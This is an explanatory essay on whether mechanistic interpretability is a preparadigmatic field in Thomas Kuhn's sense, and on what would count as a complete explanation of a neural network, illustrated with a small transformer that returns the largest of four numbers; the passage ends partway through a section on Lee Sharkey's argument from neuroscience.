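# Is interpretability preparadigmatic, and what would a complete explanation of a neural network be?

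## What is interpretability trying to explain, and what does "preparadigmatic" mean?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Researchers have found a good deal of structure in these networks, but they have not agreed on what would count as fully explaining one. This has led to two disputes. The first is about the state of the field, which people in it often call "preparadigmatic". The word goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field that has not yet settled on a common way of working. The second is about whether "a complete explanation of a neural network" can be defined precisely enough for researchers to check whether they have one.

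### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then applies a simple fixed function. The multipliers are called weights, and no programmer writes them. They start out random, and a training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers only have to design this procedure, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

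Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and recompute every intermediate value, but this doesn't explain how the arithmetic performs the task. Guessing from how a person would do it is unreliable. The review gives the example of modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2). A person might add and carry, but a small network that learned the task used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

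An even simpler task can introduce the vocabulary, one that researchers have used to study whether a proof can certify an explanation. Suppose a developer trains a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Given 8, 41, 17 and 42, it should output 42. There are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

The network first looks up each of the four numbers in a learned table and replaces it with a vector of, say, 32 numbers. These vectors are activations, as is every other value the network computes on the way to its answer. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with each input.

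An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the head computes a score $s_j$ for each of the four inputs by multiplying activations with learned matrices. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, $a_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, and blends vectors from the four inputs in those proportions. A final matrix turns the blend into 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a researcher finds that $s_j$ rises by 0.5 whenever the input number increases by 1. On the input above, the head would take about 62% of its blend from 42, about 38% from 41 and almost nothing from 8 and 17. "The head picks out the largest number" would be a fair summary, but it would omit that the final matrix still has to produce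 42 from a blend that is more than a third 41.

Features are harder to define. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a feature as any interpretable property encoded in neurons, and formally as a direction in activation space. In the running example there might be a "size" direction: a unit vector $d$ such that $v \cdot d$ rises steadily with the number that produced the activation $v$. But the two descriptions are not equivalent, because every activation space has infinitely many directions, most of which match no property that anyone could name. Lee Sharkey, the first author of the review above, concedes in the essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that there is still no satisfactory definition.

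A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and a circuit as a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ that carries out one coherent computation. If the transformer had two heads and only one contributed to the output, the circuit for "output the largest" would be the lookup table, that head, the final matrix and the connections between them.

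To test such a claim, researchers use ablation, which means removing a part's contribution, or replacing it with another value, and seeing what changes. They might set the second head's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and run the network again. If the answers stay correct, that is some evidence that the head lies outside the circuit. The first head probably belongs in the circuit if ablating it makes the answers wrong. Researchers couldn't establish either point by only observing activations, because an activation can correlate with the right answer without affecting the network's output.

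Sparse autoencoders are a response to an awkward fact about single neurons. Ideally each neuron would stand for one feature, and in practice many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that features have to share. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$ over a learned dictionary of vectors $d_i$, perhaps 256 of them for a 32-number activation, with most of the coefficients $f_i$ at zero. In a common version, training minimises

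$$\lVert x - \textstyle\sum_i f_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many dictionary items at once. Researchers then look at which inputs switch each item on, in the hope of finding something they can name, such as "this number is above 50". The size of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$ are the researcher's choice.

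These tools belong mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by how its internal parts cause it. Sharkey and colleagues divide its reverse-engineering work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and checking the descriptions. The third step is difficult because, although ablating an attention head can show that a description is wrong, it is much less clear what would show that a set of descriptions is complete.

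### Kuhn's account of how a science develops

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that sciences do not grow simply by accumulating truths. Most scientists, most of the time, work inside a paradigm, meaning the concepts, methods, model solutions and standards of success that their community shares. A paradigm begins with a particular achievement. According to the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, that achievement must be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and it must leave them plenty of problems to work on.

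A field is preparadigmatic before it has such an achievement. Kuhn's best-known example is research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction and the generation of charge by rubbing as the basic phenomena. They explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and postponed studying conduction for as long as they could. A smaller group held that attraction and repulsion were equally basic, and had just as much difficulty explaining conduction. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but struggled to explain attraction and repulsion.

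These people all did real experiments, and most of them read one another's work, but they didn't agree on which facts a theory of electricity had to cover. For example, early writers on electricity almost never mentioned that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical.

The fluid school broke the deadlock by following a hunch from its own one-sided theory. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it. Attempts to do so led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, and Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar became the most effective argument for his theory. Within a generation or so most electricians had adopted the theory, even though they knew it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and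 electricians took sides for many years, though they soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart. Both camps kept using what they had learned from Franklin's theory.

Kuhn calls work under an accepted paradigm normal science, and *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* compares it to doing jigsaws. A puzzle in this sense has an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. A child can make a picture by scattering the pieces on a table, but that does not solve the jigsaw. Similarly, a physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must show from optical theory that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. If he cannot, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing.

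Normal science also turns up anomalies, findings that the paradigm should explain but does not. Most of them do little harm. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point where it comes closest to the Earth) was half of what astronomers observed. A few people suggested changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply the law. Kuhn doubts there is a general rule for when an anomaly becomes serious. It may threaten a basic assumption, block a practical use, or resist solution for too long.

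When anomalies lead researchers to question the paradigm's basic assumptions, the field is in crisis. Researchers propose more and more rival versions of the theory, openly express discontent, turn to philosophy and argue about fundamentals. A crisis can end in three ways. Researchers may solve the problem within the old paradigm after all, the community may leave it for a later generation, or there may be a paradigm shift, in which the community replaces the old paradigm, in whole or in part, with an incompatible one. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought that no rule for weighing solved puzzles against unsolved ones dictates the choice between paradigms, and that reasonable scientists can disagree about it.

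Kuhn says that research in a crisis looks very much like research in the preparadigmatic period, except that the disagreement is smaller and better defined. This makes his scheme awkward to apply to a current field. If researchers are arguing about fundamentals, we can't tell whether their field is preparadigmatic or in crisis unless we also know whether they once agreed.

### What Kuhn changed later

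Critics complained, with some justice, that Kuhn used "paradigm" for too many things. One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses. In a postscript to the second edition, Kuhn reduced them to two. The broad sense, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, is everything the members of a community share that explains why they mostly understand each other and reach similar judgements. It includes formulas they use without argument, pictures of what the world contains, and values such as accuracy and consistency.

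In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one component of that matrix, the solved problems that students work through and later imitate. Kuhn called these exemplars and thought them the more important idea. He illustrates them with Newton's second law, $f = ma$. For a falling body it becomes $mg = m\,d^2s/dt^2$, and for a simple pendulum $mg \sin\theta = -ml\,d^2\theta/dt^2$. Somebody who knows only the general formula will not know what to write down for a gyroscope. Students learn to find the right form by doing problems until they can see a new situation as like an old one. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and serves as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

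In the postscript, Kuhn also revised his idea of a preparadigmatic field, granting that the competing schools of an immature science each have a paradigm of their own. A mature science has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and more or less guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. The question for interpretability is therefore whether it has a paradigm of this second kind, since any group with some common habits would have a paradigm in the weaker sense.

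Kuhn added that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of practitioners, which may have fewer than a hundred members, and only secondarily to a subject matter. Anyone who calls interpretability preparadigmatic therefore has to say which group they mean. Whether the label fits may well depend on whether interpretability researchers count as a branch of machine learning or of neuroscience. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* holds that they inherit their paradigm from neuroscience.

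### A shared framework and a precise criterion

People who call interpretability preparadigmatic are saying that its researchers don't share a framework, and the evidence for that is in what those researchers teach, cite, imitate and argue about. The lack of a precise definition of a finished explanation is a separate problem, though they often treat the two as the same complaint. One person could solve the second problem by writing down a good definition, even if every colleague ignored it.

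Physicists after Newton shared a framework but had no agreed statement of what made an explanation successful. Kuhn argues, in the chapter after *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, that scientists can agree that someone like Newton has permanently solved a group of problems and still disagree about which features of the solution make it permanent, or may not even try to say. They worked by imitating earlier solutions, and they could see that a new solution was good without a general definition of a good mechanical explanation. For example, before Newton published his laws, Huygens had solved the problem of the solid pendulum by treating it as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a tank by treating the flow as if it were Huygens's pendulum.

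The search for a way to find longitude at sea had the reverse combination. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. Astronomers worked on tables of the moon's position, and the clockmaker John Harrison worked on clocks that would keep accurate time on a rolling ship. They agreed that the problem was to know the time at a reference port, but on little else. They had different training and instruments, and neither side took the other's work as a model. Everyone understood the half-degree requirement the same way, though Harrison and the prize commissioners quarrelled for years over what the Act meant by also requiring the method to be practicable and useful at sea.

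Kuhn would probably warn interpretability researchers against expecting too much from a definition. He says that worries about whether psychology is a science fade when a group comes to agree about its past and present accomplishments, not when someone finds the right definition. Even if that is true of communities, a definition can help a researcher judge whether a particular explanation leaves something out. For the small transformer, the standard for correct behaviour is already exact, and a computer can run all 16,777,216 inputs and compare each answer with the true maximum. A perfect score would prove that the network always finds the largest number, but it would not settle whether "the head picks out the largest number" adequately explains how it does so.

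## What do researchers and philosophers count as understanding a network?

Whether "the head picks out the largest number" adequately explains the small transformer depends on what the explanation is for, and researchers have answered that question in many different ways. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) found that few machine learning researchers who called their models interpretable said what they meant by it. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, which researchers would have to separate before they could make progress.

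Some of the researchers Lipton discusses wanted people to be able to trust a model. Others hoped to learn about causes in the world, to find out whether a model would still work in new conditions, to inform a human decision-maker, or to check that decisions were fair. An explanation can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients presumably survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have put them in danger. A full account of the model's arithmetic would show a doctor that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but to spot the problem the doctor would also have to know how hospitals treat people with asthma.

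Lipton also separates explanations of how a model works, which he calls transparency, from explanations given after the fact. Transparency can mean several things. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and do every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training algorithm is transparent if, for example, someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. An explanation after the fact might be a sentence of justification or a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered, and it may leave out the mechanism entirely. Lipton remarks that humans, if they are interpretable at all, are interpretable in this last way.

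### The explanation that lists every weight

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge explanations by how interpretable and how complete they are. An explanation is more interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that is meaningful to them. It is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They point out that anyone who has a neural network can give a perfectly complete explanation of it by revealing all its operations and parameters.

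If the small transformer's attention head uses four matrices of 32 by 32 weights, and we leave out any weights that mark the position of each number, the model has 8,192 weights: 2,048 in the lookup table (64 × 32), 4,096 in the head (4 × 32 × 32) and 2,048 in the final matrix (32 × 64). At 400 to the page, they would fill about twenty pages, and another page could explain how to combine them. A reader could then work out the answer for 8, 41, 17 and 42 with about 12,500 multiplications, which would take about 35 hours at ten seconds each. The result would be 64 scores, with the highest for 42.

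That reader would have a correct record of every step, but would probably not have noticed that the head favours larger numbers. If someone changed the 8 to a 9, the reader would have to start again.

The reason the list fails as an explanation is less obvious, and different diagnoses lead to different definitions of a good explanation. The simplest diagnosis is that the list is too long. ResNet, the image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, has about 50 million parameters and needs about 10 billion operations for one image. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation would need more than 3,000 years. But length may not be the only problem. If it were, the list would become a good explanation once the network was small enough. Lipton accepts something like this for simulatability, since he says a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision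 tree. Yet if we shrank the small transformer until the multiplications took ten minutes, a person who did them might still have no idea what the head was doing.

Another diagnosis is that the list uses the wrong vocabulary, since it includes the value of the 3,071st weight but nothing about size. We might also object that it doesn't separate what matters from what doesn't. If the transformer had a second head that contributed nothing to the output, the list would include another 4,096 weights for it. The list also contains no generalisations. It determines what happens on any given input, but the reader has to run the calculation to find out, and it provides no shortcut to a claim about all inputs at once.

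Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to assess a method by how it behaves along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. They also warn against settling at the simple end of that curve. People who rate explanations tend to prefer simpler ones, so a method that researchers tune to please them may persuade users without informing them. This is sensible advice for researchers comparing methods, but it does not help them decide when an explanation is finished, because Gilpin and colleagues do not try to separate explanations that pass from those that fail.

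### What "mechanistic" means

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic", so the word alone doesn't settle what counts as understanding a network. In the narrow technical sense, interpretability research is mechanistic only if it makes a claim about causes. In the broad technical sense, any exploration of a model's internals qualifies. In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to a particular movement of researchers, and in the broad cultural sense, it covers the whole field of interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between that movement and an older community that was already studying the internals of language-processing models.

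Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier that correctly predicts, from the small transformer's activations, whether an input number is above 50. This work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the network may not use the information the classifier found. Two people could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether the work was mechanistic.

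Even researchers who adopt the causal sense have not agreed on what a finished causal description would contain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, report that the mechanistic interpretability community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although they point to a recent proposal based on causal models. They find that many researchers instead rely on the working assumptions that activations encode the variables of an internal calculation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can understand to some degree, though each assumption could be false of a given network.

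Simon and colleagues are mainly interested in training, and hope that a theory of it will show when such assumptions hold. They also want to know how and why mechanisms form. Someone with that interest might find even a perfect account of the small transformer's head unsatisfying, because it would not explain why training produced a head that scores numbers by size. But Simon and colleagues don't want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as big as the world and of little use.

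### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a standard way to sort descriptions of a computing system. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds up prices, and addition is appropriate because it has the properties we expect of a fair bill, such as giving the same total whatever order the goods come in. Its algorithm might be to add digit by digit and carry, and the implementation might use toothed wheels or transistors.

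At the computational level, the small transformer returns the largest of four numbers, which is what training rewarded. The algorithmic description covers the scores that rise with size, the shares that the head computes from them, and the final matrix that recovers the answer from the blend. The matrix multiplications and the chip that performs them belong to the implementation. On this scheme, the list of weights completely describes the implementation but leaves out the other two levels, and this explains why the list is inadequate better than its length does.

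The levels are largely independent, so a complete answer at one does not supply the others. A program that sorts four numbers and returns the last has the same computational description as the transformer but a different algorithm. Marr's scheme also does not settle where the algorithm stops and the implementation begins. In the running example, the head takes 62% of its blend from 42 and 38% from 41. These percentages are a detail of how the network approximates the algorithm if that algorithm is "pick the largest", but they are part of the algorithm if it is "blend the inputs in proportions that favour the larger ones, then decode".

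### All the relevant details, or as few as possible?

Philosophers of science have argued for some time about how much detail an explanation should contain. In *Are More Details Better?*, Craver and Kaplan (2020) argue that a complete mechanistic explanation contains all the details relevant to the phenomenon and no others. On their account, adding relevant details improves an explanation, other things being equal, but adding irrelevant ones does not. They reject some critics' charge that anyone who favours mechanistic explanation must think a model is complete only if it describes everything about the mechanism, and that every extra detail improves it. On that view, the ideal explanation of a neural network would be the list of its weights.

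What is relevant depends on the question, and in their account a question is always about why one thing happened rather than another. The transformer answered 42 rather than 8 because the head gave 8 less than one ten-millionth of the blend, and that is nearly the whole explanation. It is harder to explain why it answered 42 rather than 41. The head gave 41 more than a third of the blend, so the explanation has to cover how the final matrix tells two neighbouring numbers apart. An explanation can therefore be complete for one question and incomplete for the other, even though the network and the input are the same.

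In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a causal model that entails the event, then removes or loosens every part as far as he can while the model still entails it. Whatever remains made a difference to the event. The head's score rises by 0.5 for each step in size. If the final matrix would still have put 42 first with any value above 0.2, replacing "exactly 0.5" with "more than 0.2" improves the explanation, because the exact value made no difference to the answer.

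This is less opposed to Craver and Kaplan than it sounds, since they can also say that a value is irrelevant to a contrast if it could have been different without changing the answer. What counts as relevant depends largely on how precisely someone describes the thing to be explained. If the question is why the score for 42 was 11.3 and not 11.2, the exact slope matters, and thousands of weights may too. If the question is precise enough, an explanation that contains only what makes a difference becomes something like the complete list. On either account, a researcher can avoid this only by first deciding how much precision to ask for.

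Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, disagree with the mechanists more clearly. Fluids made of quite different molecules show the same large-scale patterns of flow, and so does a crude model in which particles hop between the points of a grid. No description of water molecules, however accurate, would explain why other fluids flow in the same way. On their view, we explain the shared patterns by showing that the molecular differences don't matter. Similarly, someone might train a hundred small transformers from different random starting weights, find that they all learn to return the maximum, and want to know why. A mechanist can reply that this is a separate question from how any one of them does it, and I think the reply is fair as far as it goes. But a researcher who cares about the general question will think that a hundred complete circuit diagrams don't answer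 it.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the most explicit attempt to apply these ideas to neural networks. They hold that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. A language model only turns a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. The product people use adds a way of choosing from those probabilities, and often tools or further models. Reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before it answers is a way of explaining this larger system, so it falls outside the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction is an accident of the field's history. It also has a drawback, because people interact with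 systems, whose behaviour may not be easy to predict from the model alone.

Ontic, a term from philosophy, here means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The metal rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart on average. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

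The ontic requirement is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on an argument philosophers use to defend scientific theories: it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so many new findings without being roughly true. They argue that if a network predicts well on new data, its internal states probably correspond to something in the world. By the same argument, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations respond to interventions as representations should, the explanation probably matches the structure inside the network.

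Franklin's theory of electricity explained the Leyden jar and led to the lightning rod, even though the electrical fluid it described does not exist. Similarly, a successful explanation of a network is decent evidence that something in the network behaves roughly as described, but weaker evidence that each feature the researcher has named is a real part.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. The sorting program would be behaviourally faithful to a transformer that never makes mistakes. Explanatory faithfulness is more demanding and, in Marr's terms, is a requirement on the algorithm. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations at layer $i$, and let $s_i$ be the activations that the explanation predicts for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to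 the extent that $s_i$ matches $x_i$ at every layer. The sorting program is not explanatorily faithful, because it has no steps that correspond to the head's scores or its blend.

The definition does not specify what "closely" means. "This activation represents the size of the number" gives one coordinate, but the small transformer's activation has 32, and somebody has to decide what the explanation predicts about the rest and how much an error there matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network can only be interpreted at some scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. They conclude that the best explanation depends on what its reader wants to do with it. Somebody who wants a safety guarantee may need far more precision than somebody who wants to nudge the model's behaviour. It also depends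 on the concepts the reader already has and on theoretical assumptions built into the method. For instance, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that the network's concepts are sparse and correspond to directions.

A more serious difficulty is that the list of weights meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a valid explanation. It concerns the model, refers to real parts, traces an unbroken chain of causes, and can be tested by anyone. It also matches every activation exactly, so it has perfect explanatory faithfulness by the formula above. They recognise that a full trace of the computation, which they call the straightforward explanation, is always available and valid by their definition. They hold that it is not a good explanation, so they need a separate account of what makes an explanation good.

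### Can a list of virtues exclude the trivial explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give that account in a second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They collect properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, drawing on four traditions: Bayesian statistics, Kuhn's list of what scientists value in a theory, the physicist David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and the view that explanations should appeal to laws. They then assess the straightforward explanation against these properties.

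| Virtue | What it requires | Does the straightforward explanation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation fits the observed data | Yes |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that rule a lot out | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects many observations instead of treating each alone | No |
| Simplicity | It posits few things, or takes few bits to state | No |
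| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that its author did not have | No |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. They judge that the straightforward explanation fails all three, but some of these verdicts are doubtful. They define the straightforward explanation as a trace of the computation on one input, but in assessing it they also treat it as a complete representation of the model. A trace for one input predicts nothing about other inputs, whereas a complete representation, such as the full list of weights, predicts the output on every input. The list should therefore get the highest possible mark for fruitfulness, which they define as the probability that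 an explanation assigns to new data.

Their formula for co-explanation has a similar problem. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an explanation $E$, it is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

which measures how much more probable the explanation makes the observations together than it would if each stood alone. Suppose the observations are a network's outputs on given inputs. An explanation that predicts each of them with certainty assigns them probability 1, separately and together, so the result is log 1 = 0. The list of weights scores zero, and so would a perfect explanation two lines long.

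Ruling out the list therefore depends mostly on simplicity. Even the test for being hard to vary depends on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases $\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where Acc is accuracy and $k$ is a measure of complexity. Rounding a weight to fewer digits will often leave the accuracy alone and make the list simpler, so the list fails the test, but only because of $k$. They also say that the right measure of simplicity is an open question in interpretability, so the framework leaves unsettled the virtue it most needs to rule out the list. One can count the things an explanation posits, the bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank two explanations differently. The virtues can also conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is less simple, and the framework helps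 a researcher see what they are giving up.

### Whether people could understand the answer

All this assumes that there is something in the network that a person could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of that intelligence's important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define the class exactly. They want to rule out "alien concepts", meaning concepts that a network relies on but that no explanation could translate into human terms.

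They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. They argue instead that the field needs at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on. If it were false, a description of a network could contain all the relevant details, in Craver and Kaplan's sense, and still be impossible for anyone to follow.

In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an understandable explanation might be one whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters and does not depend on the number of inputs. This would exclude both the list of the small transformer's 8,192 weights and the table of its answers to all 16,777,216 inputs, which are trivial explanations. But the condition is about how explanations scale across networks of different sizes, so it has no clear meaning for a single network, where any one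 explanation has a fixed length.

### Explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that explaining behaviours one by one will never be enough. They criticise what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in explainable AI, in which researchers match a method to a particular user and context. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which parts of the input influenced it. That may be all a user needs, but it doesn't explain how the system works as a whole or let anyone predict what it will do in new circumstances.

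Kästner and Crook want researchers to study large networks as biologists study organisms, by looking for patterns, breaking the system into parts with distinct functions, locating those parts, and manipulating them experimentally. The goal is to explain the system's functional organisation, meaning how its relevant components work together to produce its behaviour. They call such an explanation holistic, and distinguish it from what the field calls a global explanation, which can be as simple as a graph of how one input feature affects a model's outputs on average. They concede that this work may take far more time and labour than applying existing methods.

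One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests, and a method that only highlighted the label would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

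The example supports looking inside the network, but it gives less support to explaining all of it, since the researchers who found these neurons were far from having a complete account of CLIP. The goal of explaining the whole network is also in some tension with Kästner and Crook's opening definition of opacity. They say a system is opaque to the extent that somebody lacks knowledge of the elements relevant to their goals, so it can be opaque to one person and not to another. They grant that a system may need less explaining when little is at stake. For a high-stakes system, they would presumably reply that nobody knows beforehand which part will matter, which is a reason to want a complete explanation, but one based on safety rather than on the concept of explanation.

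Philosophers can make some of these questions easier to test, though they cannot settle most of them by reasoning alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research already contains assumptions about concepts and explanation, and that philosophers should be continuing partners in examining them. Jacqueline Harding's (2023) work on representation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, is a good example. On her account, an activation in the small transformer represents the size of a number only if it carries information about size, the network uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent size. The last condition means that if we copied the activation for 42 into the place where the network had read 8, the network should tend to treat the 8 as a 42. Each condition corresponds to an experiment. However, the account does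 not set thresholds, such as how much information is enough, and the definition of a feature remains in dispute.

### What the accounts share, and what "relevant" is relative to

People who want to know how a network works, rather than just get a helpful comment on one of its decisions, agree on more than their terminology suggests. They all want an explanation that also holds for cases the researcher hasn't examined. Almost all want it to leave out some detail. Most also want it to identify what made a difference to the output, which takes more than a correlation.

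Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the audience matters. Gilpin and colleagues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, hold that a description fails as an explanation if its readers cannot understand it, and readers differ in what they can understand. Craver and Kaplan, like Strevens, hold that once someone has asked a definite question, which details are relevant is a fact about the world. A textbook may leave out relevant details to help its readers, but on this view those details are still relevant. Two researchers may therefore disagree about whether an explanation of the transformer is complete because one is asking whether a colleague could follow it and the other is asking whether any cause is missing.

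There is a similar problem with levels. Someone working at the computational level will think "it returns the largest number" covers everything important, while someone who wants the algorithm will say this only restates the task. Kästner and Crook reasonably say that a functional component may be a neuron, a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons, but this leaves researchers free to divide the same network in different ways.

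The deepest disagreement is over relevance, because "leaves out nothing relevant" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the details must be relevant to. The accounts variously specify a contrast between outputs, a set of inputs, a degree of precision, or a purpose. Suppose the small transformer gives the wrong answer on 2,000 of its 16,777,216 inputs, and in all of them the two largest numbers differ by one. A researcher who wants to know how the network usually finds the maximum can ignore these errors, but an engineer who has to guarantee its answers will want to know exactly how the final matrix produces, say, 41 when the maximum is 42. The two could agree about every weight and activation and still disagree about whether an explanation was complete, until they settled which inputs it had to cover and how precisely.

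## Is interpretability preparadigmatic?

Researchers who disagree about what an explanation must cover can still share methods, model solutions and a sense of what good work looks like, as physicists did after Newton. But in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who helped found mechanistic interpretability, called their field preparadigmatic and complained that it had no shared sense of how to evaluate work. Researchers from deep learning wanted benchmarks, standard tests that give every method a score, while those from human-computer interaction wanted trials with users. Olah and colleagues suggested that researchers instead treat interpretability as a natural science and study a network much as a biologist studies an organism.

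They also reported that researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features at all. Some took it almost for granted that a neuron could detect wheels or dogs' heads, while others thought that people who claimed to have found such neurons had misinterpreted them. The early electricians Kuhn described similarly could not agree on which facts a theory of electricity had to cover.

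### Sharkey's argument from neuroscience

Lee Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has never been preparadigmatic, because it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from two older traditions. These are computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and connectionism, which explains thought with networks of simple units. He makes this argument in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a June 2025 post that began as a talk at Google DeepMind.

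The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that several representations can be added together, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. The methods also have precedents in neuroscience. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel worked out what neurons in the visual system did by finding the images that made them fire, and interpretability researchers now search datasets for the inputs that activate a neuron most. Neuroscientists burn or cool brain tissue to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network for the same reason. The two fields also share a standard for what counts as a contribution. Both accepted the discovery of a neuron that responded to a particular person, Jennifer Aniston in neuroscience and Donald Trump in interpretability.

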